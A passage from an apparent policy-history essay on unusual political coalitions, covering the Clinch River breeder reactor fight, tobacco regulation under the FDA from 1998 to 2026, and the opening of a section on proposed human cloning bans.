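In spring 1982, 15 environmental, peace, church and research organisations formed the Taxpayers Coalition Against Clinch River. According to Ralph Nader's *Technological Dinosaur*, members included Friends of the Earth, Nader's Congress Watch, the United Methodist Church, the free-market Council for a Competitive Economy and the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns against government spending. The Heritage Foundation worked alongside the coalition.

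Jill Lancelot of the National Taxpayers Union, one of the first organisers, told the magazine Southern Exposure that you could talk about health, safety and the environment "until you were blue in the face", but that the economic arguments formed a bridge between liberals and conservatives. The magazine's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Bagged* also describes how field organisers in 30 communities worked out what the reactor's cost could have bought locally. Steelworkers in Pittsburgh sent their senator 12 frozen turkeys with the message "Freeze this Turkey".

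Earlier votes suggest that Lancelot was right about the bridge. In 1977 a House amendment to end the project lost 162 to 246, according to the League of Conservation Voters (1977), an environmental group that rates members of Congress. A proposal that year to make industry pay at least half of any cost above $2.5 billion lost by only 196 to 206 (League of Conservation Voters, *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II*, 1977). Some of the extra votes probably came from members who found a cost limit milder than cancellation, but the argument about money clearly reached members whom the argument about bombs had not.

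Most conservatives supported nuclear power, which made it harder for them to oppose the reactor. In *Clinch River* (1982), a short Heritage Foundation paper, Henry Sokolski, a visiting scholar there, therefore rejected the idea that the reactor was a test of support for the industry. He argued that it could harm the technology it was meant to promote, and that a separate federal programme of breeder research would continue without it. England, who wrote a longer paper with Sokolski as a consultant, also wanted that research to continue, but added that conservatives would undoubtedly go on supporting Clinch River if cancelling it meant the end of American nuclear power.

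Heritage turned against the reactor partly for political reasons. Sokolski testified against the project while the foundation still supported it, and its research director, Phil Truluck, asked him to explain. Instead of making the economic argument, Sokolski asked why Heritage was supporting the country's most expensive public works project in the home state of Howard Baker, the moderate Republican Senate leader whom its staff detested. Truluck had not known where the reactor was, and Heritage soon changed sides, as Sokolski (2019) recalls in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*. When a reporter raised the quarrel with Baker for Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982), Sokolski dismissed its importance but did not deny it.

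Warren Chernock, a senior executive at the reactor maker Combustion Engineering, also helped in private. He feared that the breeder and the plants it needed would cost so much that the government would end up subsidising the whole industry, making it impossible to tell the true cost of any reactor. Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists would predict such an ally, although Chernock wanted fewer subsidies, not a rule that hurt competitors.

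### What the reactor would cost

The AEC's first estimate of the reactor's cost, in 1971, was $400 million, of which electric utilities promised $257 million. The estimate rose to $699 million within about two years, and by 1982 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the project, put the total at $3.6 billion, with the utilities' pledge still at $257 million.

Opponents preferred a figure of $8.8 billion, which also came from GAO. The two totals differed mostly because they counted different things. In its *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982), GAO found no reason to question the department's figures for building the plant and its main components, but objected that they left out the plutonium fuel. GAO's larger total also included about $3.9 billion in interest, on the reasoning that a government in deficit has to borrow what it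 spends.

England's paper arrived at $8–11 billion in a similar way, adding $4 billion in interest, up to $1 billion for plutonium, up to $1.3 billion for delays, and $800 million for reprocessing and making fuel. Whether to count interest is debatable, because government agencies often leave it out of a project's stated cost, while a private utility has to include it.

The cost of stopping was also in dispute. Sokolski's Heritage paper put it at under $50 million. Senator Strom Thurmond, who supported the reactor, put it at $300–500 million in the Congressional Record (1983). Even the higher figure was far less than the $2.5 billion the department still needed to finish the reactor.

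### One vote short, then sixteen ahead

The coalition nearly won in its first year. In September 1982 the Senate voted to keep the project by a margin of one, while three senators thought to oppose it were out of town. On 14 December the House voted 217 to 196 to remove all the money, but the Senate restored it by 49 to 48, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982). The final compromise paid for site preparation and engineering but no new construction. Congress also told the Department of Energy to look for more private money, and in May 1983 the House voted 388 to 1 to refuse further funds unless industry paid a substantial share.

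Under the department's August plan, the government would provide $1.5 billion of the remaining $2.5 billion and private sources $1 billion. But $175 million of the private money was what the utilities already owed, with interest. Another $150 million would come from selling shares in the project, and investors would lend the other $675 million. The government would guarantee the loans, cover any cost overruns and compensate the investors if Congress changed the tax laws they were relying on. According to a House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power hearing, *Clinch River* (1983), tax relief alone could give investors a return of up to 37%.

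The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that the plan would cost the government more than paying for the reactor directly. The plan would save the Treasury $666 million up to 1990 but add $2.6 billion to the deficit between 1990 and 2021, mainly because income from the reactor's electricity would go to repay the lenders. After discounting later sums by 6.75% a year, since money due later is worth less, the CBO put the plan's extra cost at $248 million.

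This result depended on an assumption about electricity prices. Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican who led the reactor's defence, asked the CBO's director, Rudolph Penner, what would happen if the government sold the power under the existing arrangement with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company. Penner replied that the comparison would reverse if the government received a lower price than private owners, but he saw no reason why the government should receive less. The CBO stood by its study, and opponents quoted its figure throughout the debate.

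Gordon Humphrey, a conservative New Hampshire Republican for whom Sokolski now worked, led the opposition with Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat. On 26 October 1983 the Senate backed Humphrey's motion to drop the money by 56 to 40. According to Southern Exposure, eight senators who had supported the reactor in 1982 switched sides. Sokolski writes that 16 deciding votes came from former supporters, but each switch changes the margin by two, so eight switches would account for the 16-vote margin.

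### How much credit the coalition deserves

Scott Denman, a veteran organiser, told Southern Exposure that uniting left and right had doomed the reactor. In *That Clinches It*, Nader also credited a new coalition of progressives and conservatives opposed to corporate subsidies. Both had taken part in the campaign, and the voting record suggests that the reactor was in trouble before the coalition formed.

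House opponents of the reactor lost by 91 votes in 1975, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1975), by 84 in 1977, and by only 20 in July 1981 (League of Conservation Voters, 1981). The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* reported that a House committee had voted 22 to 18 against the reactor in May 1981, and that conservatives had called it a costly boondoggle. The Senate backed the reactor by 48 to 46 in November 1981, so the coalition's first year of work narrowed the margin there by a single vote. The comparison is rough because these votes were on different motions, but most of the shift in the House clearly came before spring 1982.

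The economic case against the breeder grew much stronger in those years. In the early 1970s planners expected electricity use to go on growing by 7% a year. Growth then slowed sharply, and in 1982 use fell by 1.9%, the first drop since the Second World War. Utilities cancelled reactors, and new uranium finds in Australia, Canada and the United States pushed uranium prices down until American mines closed for lack of buyers. Breeder projects were also stalling in West Germany, Britain and Japan, where American taxpayers' groups played no part.

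The rescue plan seems to have turned more senators against the reactor. Senator Roger Jepsen, an Iowa Republican, had voted for it in 1982 because of the energy secretary's assurances about private money. He now opposed it because the government would still guarantee more than $1 billion, and told the Senate that the country needed the technology, "but not at this price". Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican who chaired the subcommittee on nuclear regulation and firmly supported nuclear power, also objected to the guarantees.

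The reactor's supporters also formed an unlikely alliance, though its breadth was not enough to save the project. McClure's list of them included the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the civil rights organisation NAACP, the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. The administration also offered minority-owned firms $100 million of the work, hoping for votes from the Congressional Black Caucus.

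Falling uranium prices do not fully explain the outcome. Stockman had made much the same economic argument in 1977, when the House voted heavily for the reactor. The coalition helped make that argument respectable among conservatives who had treated the project as a test of loyalty to nuclear power. It also benefited from press attention, since reporters found the alliance newsworthy. It probably helped bring about the rescue plan too, because the project had survived by one vote and had to offer its critics something. The most plausible account is that the coalition made a weakening project vulnerable and the plan's bad terms made the final margin so large.

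Safety may also have privately influenced some senators. In 1982 the Department of Energy filmed tests in which liquid sodium made concrete explode, because concrete contains water. A steel liner to prevent this would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A Senate staff member told Sokolski that word of the film leaked and several senators changed their votes. The story is second-hand and the staff member anonymous, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

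### Why "no more money" was easier to agree on

The coalition made a clear demand and won it in full, but the demand was not technical. As the five questions show, the coalition's members had to resolve much less than the NRDC did in the licensing case.

| Question | NRDC in the licensing case | The 1982 coalition |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | The Clinch River reactor, for a core meltdown and explosion | The Clinch River reactor |
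| What must somebody test or measure? | Whether the reactor could contain the accident | Nothing |
| Who does it? | The project, with review by the NRC | Nobody; Congress withholds the money |
| What counts as passing? | No significant release of radioactivity, with no number given | Nothing would pass |
| What happens on failure? | No construction permit | Does not arise |

A demand to stop something needs fewer technical answers than a demand to regulate it. To regulate the breeder, the partners would have had to agree on how large an explosion the vessel should withstand, or how to guard plutonium in transit between plants. Friends of the Earth and the Heritage Foundation could hardly have agreed on either, because Friends of the Earth did not want a breeder industry even if it was safe, while Heritage would have welcomed a profitable one. They could seek to cancel a single project without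 resolving that disagreement.

The environmentalists had been trying in Congress to remove the reactor's funding since 1975, so the coalition did not dilute their demand. The main change was in the reason they gave in public. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1983) still gave plutonium and sodium as the reasons to oppose the project. The demand about meltdowns fared worse. McClure told the Senate in October 1983 that nobody was still contesting the licence, and once the project ended the question had no practical importance.

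The vote therefore set no rule on whether the next breeder must be designed to contain a core meltdown, or whether plutonium fuel should be allowed at all. Federal breeder research continued, with the approval of Humphrey and Heritage, and took about a tenth of the government's energy research budget even without Clinch River. The cost argument also gave conservatives no reason to oppose a cheaper reactor with the same dangers. In 2022 the Tennessee Valley Authority announced a programme that could put new reactors on the same site (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *Clinch River in the Spotlight*, 2022).

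## Tobacco: from the 1998 bill to testing before sale

The coalition against the Clinch River reactor only had to agree that one project should end, but the campaign to regulate tobacco wanted something harder to write into law. Health groups wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, to control what goes into cigarettes and to review evidence before new products went on sale. Congress passed such a law in 2009, after two failed attempts. The law requires testing before sale, but its standard for approval has no numerical threshold, and cigarettes already on the market never had to meet it.

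### Nicotine as a drug

In 1988 the Coalition on Smoking OR Health, an alliance of the cancer, heart and lung charities, petitioned the FDA to regulate some cigarettes as drugs. In the 1990s the health groups wanted the agency to treat nicotine as a drug, limit nicotine and other ingredients, and require manufacturers to justify new products before selling them.

American law defines a drug partly by its purpose, and the tobacco companies denied that they intended cigarettes to act on the body. David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, therefore looked for evidence that companies deliberately controlled nicotine levels. His staff found, for example, that Brown & Williamson had developed a tobacco plant called Y-1 with about twice the usual nicotine. In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug.

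The maker of a medicine must show that it is safe and effective, which no cigarette maker could do. Strictly applied, the law would have forced the FDA to ban a product that tens of millions of Americans used. Kessler's rule avoided the problem by restricting sales and advertising to minors, without limiting ingredients or requiring tests. In March 2000 the Supreme Court nevertheless rejected the FDA's claim of authority over tobacco by five votes to four, partly because it thought Congress could not have meant to give the agency a power that led logically to a ban. Testing before sale now required a new statute, with a standard that some tobacco products could meet.

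In June 1997 the tobacco companies reached a national settlement with state attorneys general, who were suing them over the cost of treating smokers, but it needed approval from Congress. The settlement would have allowed the FDA to reduce nicotine but barred it from eliminating nicotine for at least twelve years. The agency would also have had to show that a reduction was technically feasible and would not create significant demand for contraband. The 2009 law included similar conditions.

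### Growers, churches and senators

Tobacco growers had reasons to bargain with the health groups. Since the 1930s a federal quota system had limited how much leaf each farm could sell and kept prices up. Growers worried about regulation, but also about manufacturers buying cheaper leaf abroad. In March 1998 grower organisations and health groups signed a joint statement of principles. The growers accepted FDA authority over the companies that made tobacco products, and the health groups supported a continued production programme and help for farming communities. The statement, the closest thing the two sides had to a common text, set no limit for any ingredient and described no test.

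The conservative Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, also supported FDA authority through its public policy arm, led by Richard Land. So did the United Methodists and several other churches well to its left. The main sponsors in Congress came from both parties. John McCain, an Arizona Republican, led in 1998, and Mike DeWine, an Ohio Republican, worked with Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, in 2004.

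This was only partly a left-right coalition. The alliance of Southern Baptists and liberal churches fits the term, since they agreed on little else in politics. Many growers were also conservative, but they joined mainly for a financial return. The senators made the campaign bipartisan, but much of the organised right opposed it, disliking higher cigarette taxes and a larger FDA. The technical content came almost entirely from the health groups. The churches had little reason to care how the law defined a passing product as long as it protected children, and neither did the growers as long as it left farms alone.

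### 1998: taxes, drugs and lawsuits

McCain's bill, S. 1415, started from the 1997 settlement and went further. It would have added $1.10 to the price of a pack over five years and collected about $516 billion over 25 years. Its table of contents, reproduced in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 443* (1998), begins with the FDA's jurisdiction and includes a subtitle on testing and reporting what is in the smoke. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 19 to 1 in April. The companies then withdrew their support and paid for a large advertising campaign that called the bill a tax increase.

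The Senate floor fight was mostly about other matters. Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, wanted to use some of the money to spare couples earning less than $50,000 the "marriage penalty", the extra income tax that some couples pay because they are married. William Roth of Delaware wanted to let self-employed people deduct the cost of their health insurance. A Democratic attempt to kill Gramm's amendment failed 50 to 48, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO: Tax Cuts Incorporated Into McCain Bill*. McCain accepted the tax cuts. "Clearly, people wanted a tax cut in the bill," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs 'Marriage Penalty' Tax Cut*. Supporters also feared that opponents would otherwise block the bill indefinitely.

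An amendment on illegal drugs, added the same week, banned federal money for needle exchanges. It also encouraged states to test teenagers for drugs when they applied for a driving licence and to restrict loans to students with drug convictions. California Healthline reported that Trent Lott, the Republican leader, had indicated that the bill could not pass without drug provisions. Meanwhile Judd Gregg, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, were trying to remove the bill's annual limit on what the companies might have to pay in lawsuits, which was one of the main things the industry had hoped to gain from a deal.

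By 9 June the Senate was debating Paul Coverdell's amendment to Richard Durbin's amendment to Gramm's motion to send the bill back to committee, with two of Gregg's amendments still waiting. A supporter of the bill listed these layers for colleagues and complained that they were designed to be hard to follow, so that the Senate would never vote on the bill (Congressional Record, 1998).

The 1998 tobacco bill failed in the Senate. On 17 June a motion to end debate got 57 votes to 42, three short of the 60 it needed. Wendell Ford of Kentucky and Charles Robb of Virginia, both from tobacco states, were the only Democrats to vote no, according to California Healthline's *TOBACCO: Parliamentary Move Finally Kills Senate Bill*. A second vote, 53 to 46 on a budget objection, sent the bill back to committee. Democrats held 45 seats and two of them voted no, so at least 14 Republicans must have voted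 to end debate. Gramm was not one of them, although his tax cut was in the bill.

Bundling measures in this way kept the bill alive for a while but did not win it enough votes. Each addition satisfied senators who wanted that measure without committing them to the whole bill, and the additions made the bill easier to attack as a grab bag. The FDA provisions were hardly the main target, but they could not survive on their own once the rest had failed.

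Tobacco industry donations are another explanation. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the health groups' main lobbying organisation, found that senators who consistently opposed the bill had taken far more industry money than those who supported it. The association is believable, but it cannot show that donations changed votes, since companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them.

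In November 1998 the companies settled with 46 states. Under this Master Settlement Agreement they gave up various marketing practices and promised annual payments without an end date. The states obtained the money and many of the advertising limits without Congress, but they could not give the FDA any new powers. CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* reported that after the June vote the American Cancer Society said it would not accept "piecemeal solutions". The settlement was piecemeal because it left out the technical demand.

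### 2004: the growers get their buyout

By the time the health groups tried again, the companies were buying much less American leaf, the government had cut growers' quotas by about half, and many growers wanted it to buy out the quotas and end the quota system. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, also said it supported FDA regulation.

Philip Morris had been fighting rules of this kind only a few years earlier. *Hiding in the Shadows*, which draws on the company's own documents, describes how it opposed a Massachusetts proposal to make companies disclose their ingredients. The company worked through trade associations and other businesses to create the appearance of broad local opposition, and it polled the public to find out which other industries would be most useful to draw into the conflict. Opponents of a technical demand can therefore recruit unlikely allies too.

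The company's planners were also preparing for federal rules. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* describes a 1999 internal presentation that called harm reduction a "critical regulatory issue" and recommended working with regulators on unsettled matters, such as which smoke components were important and how to measure exposure. A company that helps settle such matters can influence what a test measures, whatever the statute says.

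DeWine and Kennedy's 2004 bill already had the title that Congress would use in 2009, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The campaign kept the slogan "FDA regulation" as its demands shrank. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* points out that ordinary citizens could easily have taken the phrase to mean the extensive powers the agency has over medicines, whereas its powers over tobacco would have been weaker.

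In July 2004 the Senate voted 78 to 15 to combine FDA authority with a buyout for growers and attach both to a large corporate tax bill. The House version of the tax bill had a buyout but no FDA authority, and the negotiators who reconciled the two versions kept only the buyout. Growers and quota owners got about $10 billion, which the manufacturers paid.

The health groups had relied on the growers' demand to get their own through Congress, but nothing prevented the House negotiators from separating the two. Once the growers had their money, they no longer needed the alliance. McCain's bill had failed because it contained too many things, but the 2004 package had only two main parts and failed because one of them could pass alone.

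### 2009: a cigarette company on the same side

Congress passed the Act in June 2009, when Democrats held large majorities in both chambers and President Barack Obama supported the bill. The Senate voted 79 to 17, and most Republicans who voted were in favour. Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, led the opposition.

Altria, the renamed parent company of Philip Morris, supported the bill, but its main rivals did not. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard complained that limits on advertising would protect Marlboro's lead, and opponents nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Requiring proof before sale would also burden a small firm with a new product more than a company with laboratories and an established brand. Because Southern Baptists supported the same bill, the case fits Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists unusually well.

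### What a manufacturer has to prove

Under the Act, a product that was on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 needs no review. The FDA calls such a product "pre-existing" in its *Premarket Tobacco Product Applications and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2021). Any product introduced or modified later is new. Even changing the antimicrobial agent in the paper around a filter makes a product new, according to Helix Innovations' *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by two Altria subsidiaries and several Texas plaintiffs.

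A new tobacco product can reach the market by three routes. The full route requires a premarket application with studies of health risks, a list of ingredients, a description of the manufacturing process, samples and labels. An easier route is open to a product that is "substantially equivalent" to one on sale in February 2007, meaning that it has the same characteristics or that its differences do not raise different questions of public health. The third route covers minor changes to additives and requires even less.

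| Question | Medicine | New tobacco product, full route | New tobacco product, equivalence route |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | New drugs | Products new or changed since 15 February 2007 | The same, if they resemble a product sold on that date |
| What must somebody test or measure? | Safety and effect in patients | Health risks, and effects on who starts and who quits | Differences from the older product |
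| Who does it? | The maker, with FDA review | The maker, with FDA review | The maker, with FDA review |
| What counts as passing? | Safe and effective for its stated use | "Appropriate for the protection of the public health" | No different questions of public health |
| What happens on failure? | No sale | No sale | No sale by this route |

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* notes that the public health standard replaces the safety and effectiveness standard used for medical products. The new standard solves the problem that defeated Kessler, since a harmful product can meet it if selling the product leaves the population better off. The FDA must estimate how likely current users are to stop and non-users are to start, and must refuse the application unless the maker shows that the balance is favourable.

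The Act sets no fixed formula for weighing adults who quit smoking against teenagers who start using nicotine. Suppose a mint-flavoured vape would help 40,000 adults give up cigarettes and attract 30,000 teenagers who would otherwise have avoided nicotine. Most experts would count giving up cigarettes as the larger change for one person, but the Act does not specify how much larger, or how to count a teenager who later takes up smoking. Eleven years after the Act, Lindblom (2020) wrote in *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"* that nobody had yet determined exactly what the phrase meant. The FDA also declined to draw up a list of criteria that every product must satisfy.

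By the five questions, the Act is therefore more exact than McCain's opponents or the growers needed it to be, but it lets the agency set the standard products must meet. Oddly, the equivalence route also allows a new cigarette onto the market if it is no worse than an old one, while a vape, which has no such predecessor, normally has to make the full case. This is a central complaint in *The FDA Promises To Streamline the Dauntingly Complex Rules for Approving Nicotine Products* (2026), published in Reason, a libertarian magazine that regards vapes as far less dangerous than smoking.

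Congress could write precise requirements when it wanted to. The Act prescribes nine warning statements for cigarette packs. The FDA required eleven, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court criticised the agency for treating Congress's precision as optional. Judge Willett (2026) contrasted the case with the usual one, in which Congress legislates too broadly.

### Menthol and the nicotine floor

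The old demand for limits on ingredients led to the FDA's power to set them. After a public rulemaking, the agency can adopt a "product standard" for any ingredient, including nicotine. It must consider whether the standard is technically achievable and whether it would create significant demand for contraband, much the same considerations as in the 1997 settlement. It cannot ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

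The Act banned cigarettes flavoured with fruit, candy and similar ingredients, which few smokers bought, but it exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of the market. Most Black smokers used menthol brands. In 2008 seven former federal health secretaries objected to the exemption, and the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network withdrew its support for the bill. The sponsors argued that a menthol ban would keep the bill from passing, and left the question to the FDA. An advisory committee concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes would benefit public health. The FDA did not propose a ban until 2022, the Biden administration put off the decision, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Menthol cigarettes were still legal under federal law in 2026, although Massachusetts and California had banned their sale.

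The nicotine proposal is the most exact text the campaign produced. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the FDA proposed a maximum of 0.7 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco in cigarettes, most cigars and pipe tobacco (Petrikovsky, Gaulkin and Clissold, 2025, *Gone in a Puff of Smoke?*). Ordinary cigarette tobacco contains roughly 25 times as much. The limit, which stays above zero, is meant to make cigarettes minimally addictive or nonaddictive.

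Manufacturers say that such a limit amounts to a ban. Mitch Zeller, a former head of the FDA's tobacco centre, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* that an administration adopting the rule would be completely on the right side of the law. The text of the Act favours Zeller, but opponents could base a legal challenge on its contraband clause. Health groups objected instead that smokers might switch to vapes and pouches if the limit did not cover them. Comments closed in September 2025. In April 2026 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids was still arguing for the proposal in *Reducing Nicotine in Cigarettes Will Reduce Addiction and Save Lives*, and pointed out that the first Trump administration had originated the idea. The proposal had not become a final rule by autumn 2026.

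### Millions of applications

Vapes were barely on the market when Congress wrote the Act, which named only cigarettes, loose tobacco and smokeless tobacco. In 2016 the FDA used a clause in the Act to extend it to nearly all other tobacco products, so products already in shops needed premarket review. The agency postponed the deadline, paediatricians sued, and a court eventually set it at 9 September 2020.

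By that date the FDA had received applications covering 4.8 million products, mostly vapes. Each flavour and nicotine strength is a separate product, so one small company can have thousands. The FDA counted more than 25 million applications over the two years before October 2021. By the end of that period it had approved or denied fewer than 5% of them and had authorised three products.

The Act gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. Helix Innovations alleges in a lawsuit that the agency has never met this deadline, and the government's own auditors support much of that claim. In 2023 the health department's Inspector General found that the FDA had divided its review into acceptance, filing and substantive review, and had started the clock only at the third stage. Even by that count, the 15 products it had authorised took from 483 to 633 days. After 179 days, the FDA refused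 one set of Altria applications because they included an old version of a form.

The complaint overstates the backlog. Its introduction refers to millions of applications, but its own calculation from FDA data puts the number waiting in March 2026 at about 130,900. The FDA had cleared most of the backlog by rejecting applications.

The FDA had meanwhile developed a more specific requirement for flavoured vapes. Because flavours attracted teenagers, an applicant had to show that its flavoured product did more than a tobacco-flavoured one to help adult smokers quit or cut down. The FDA usually wanted a randomised trial, a study that followed users over time, or something equally reliable. Companies objected that earlier guidance had suggested they would probably not need new long-term studies. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, that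 the agency had not unlawfully changed its position. The Court also described the public health standard as "inherently comparative", according to the FDA Law Blog.

The ruling did not settle whether the FDA should first have proposed the requirement as a rule for public comment. In August 2026 the appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states decided in *Vertigo Vapor, L.L.C. v. FDA* (2026) that it should have. The court threw out a group of denials and told the agency to reconsider or start again with public comment. Congress had not set the standard that products must meet, and the agency developed one through internal memos and individual refusals. After seventeen years there is still no numerical threshold.

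The FDA's political leadership also changed direction in 2026. In May the agency authorised the first fruit-flavoured vapes, although a staff memo published in June found them not significantly better for smokers than tobacco-flavoured ones, according to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026). Days after the authorisation, the agency published a policy that let some vapes and pouches go on sale while their applications were pending. Senior officials in its tobacco centre had not expected the policy, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Paediatricians, health groups and parents sued in July, arguing that the policy bypasses the review Congress required (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). By October a vape maker was asking to join the case to defend the policy.

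### Was Philip Morris worth having?

Critics of the 2009 bargain said from the start that Philip Morris had helped write a law it could accept. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009) objects that the Act overrides state and local rules on product standards and premarket approval. It argues that preemption is one of the industry's main ways to stop strong policies from developing. Its best example is fire safety, where states had been free to require cigarettes that go out when nobody is smoking them, and did so while the industry blocked federal action. The Act kept that one exception but barred states from setting other product standards. The article also predicts years of lawsuits over the clauses on technical achievability and contraband. Critics had another reason to be suspicious of Philip Morris, because a federal judge had found in 2006 that it and other manufacturers had deceived the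 public about smoking for decades.

Defenders of the Act can answer that the alternative was no law, since McCain's bill had failed with every large manufacturer against it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FDA Authority Over Tobacco* calls the Act a landmark that ended the industry's special protection from federal regulation, but concedes that it has yet to fulfil its potential to save lives. States lost the power to set product standards but kept the power to restrict sales, which Massachusetts and California used against menthol. The manufacturers pay for the FDA's tobacco work through fees. Smoking among teenagers has fallen steeply since 2009, but it was already falling, and taxes, smoke-free laws and vaping have all probably contributed.

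It is less clear whether the sponsors still needed Philip Morris in 2009. They had 19 more votes than the 60 required to end debate, so they could have lost many Republicans. But they had settled the main terms by 2004, when Republicans controlled both houses and a law without any industry support was much less likely. By 2009 the text had been through several years of hearings and endorsements, and reopening it would have risked the coalition. The sponsors seem to have kept the concessions on menthol and zero nicotine because they had agreed to them when a law was harder to pass.

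A regulated firm also keeps a stake in a law after it passes, whereas the churches and growers mostly stopped campaigning. In September 2026 Altria's subsidiaries asked a Texas court to strike down the FDA's review rule and to stop the agency enforcing the Act against their products that had waited more than 180 days. They insist they want high standards and rigorous science before sale, and their complaint about delay is fair. *Altria sues FDA over tobacco product review system* (Rumney and Stempel, 2026) reports that the industry had spent heavily on access to the Trump administration, including donations to the president's campaign, inauguration and White House ballroom. R.J. Reynolds, which had fought the Act in 2009, applied to join Altria's suit.

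On 28 September the FDA (2026) said it intended to consider replacing the review rule and promised to keep applying the public health standard in the meantime. Richard Burr chairs Regulate Smarter, a trade group that welcomed the news.

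## Human cloning: a ban that both sides wanted and Congress never passed

Unlike the tobacco campaign, which won a law without an exact standard, the campaign against human cloning produced an exact text that never became law. Between 2001 and 2007 nearly every member of Congress opposed cloning a human being, but they disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for research, and no ban reached the president. The left-right coalition that formed around 2001 supported a bill to ban both.

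### One procedure with two uses

Both kinds of cloning start with somatic cell nuclear transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus of an egg, which holds almost all its genes, and replaces it with that of a somatic cell (any body cell other than an egg or sperm, such as a skin cell). Chemicals then make the egg divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. The resulting embryo is almost an exact genetic copy of the person who supplied the somatic cell. Scottish scientists used the method to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 277 attempts.

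In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned embryo in a womb to grow into a child. In research cloning, which its supporters called therapeutic, scientists keep the embryo in a dish for a few days and then extract stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. This destroys the embryo. Supporters hoped to treat diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's with cells that carried the patient's own genes, so that the immune system would not reject them.

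In 2001 this was only a hope. That November, Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, announced that it had made the first cloned human embryos. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) reports that the company put new nuclei into 19 eggs. Seven began to divide, but none grew beyond six cells, a stage too early to yield stem cells.

Opposition to reproductive cloning was broad but not very deep. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, opposed it unanimously in 2002 but could not agree on why. The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics* complained that many members of Congress objected only because the technique was unsafe, and far fewer would object once it became reliable.

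### Embryos, eggs and patents

The Catholic bishops and the National Right to Life Committee, the main anti-abortion lobby, considered a cloned embryo a human life and saw research cloning as creating that life in order to destroy it. The progressives in the coalition mostly supported abortion rights and had other reasons for wanting a ban. *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing, 2001) reported that activists on both sides of the abortion issue were already lobbying together for a total ban in July 2001.

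In January 2002 Jeremy Rifkin, a long-standing critic of the biotechnology industry, published a statement supporting a ban on cloning embryos for either purpose. Its signatories (counts range from 64 to 68) included Naomi Klein, Norman Mailer and the historian Howard Zinn. According to The Nation's *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*, they feared a market in women's eggs, objected to patents on cloned embryos and warned of commercial eugenics. They acknowledged that they might disagree with one another about reproductive issues.

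Judy Norsigian, who ran the women's health group behind the book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, also signed. In *Statement of Judy Norsigian* (2002), she told a Senate committee that her group supported taking stem cells from leftover embryos in fertility clinics. Her main objection to cloning was the number of eggs it would need. One researcher had estimated that stem cells might provide up to 1.7 million therapies a year. If one egg in every three to five produced a usable culture, that would take at least 5 to 8 million eggs annually. Most donors would be women who needed the money, and they would have to take powerful hormones whose long-term effects nobody had studied well.

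But Norsigian's group did not want the permanent ban in Rifkin's statement. Since June 2001 it had called for a ban on reproductive cloning and a moratorium on research cloning. In March 2002 more than 100 liberal leaders and experts asked the Senate for the same combination. The Center for Genetics and Society's *As Vote Nears, 100 Liberal Leaders and Experts Tell U.S. Senate* (2002) presented it as a third option between the two parties' proposals.

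Several of Rifkin's signatories were soon embarrassed. Zinn told The American Prospect, for its article *Sins of Petition*, that he regretted signing because he "didn't really know the issues". The sociologist Stanley Aronowitz could not remember signing, and a former president of the American Public Health Association switched to a petition defending research cloning. Meanwhile, the National Right to Life Committee ran advertisements saying that environmental and women's health organisations supported the total ban. The American Prospect favoured research cloning and welcomed the petition's troubles, but the retractions were on the record. The ban had real but limited support on the left, and most of the signatories who stayed wanted something milder than the bill they were helping.

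### What the bill would have banned

Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and physician, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat who also opposed abortion, sponsored the House bill. It passed 265 to 162 on 31 July 2001. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* counted 21 supporters who had voted for abortion rights at least three-quarters of the time.

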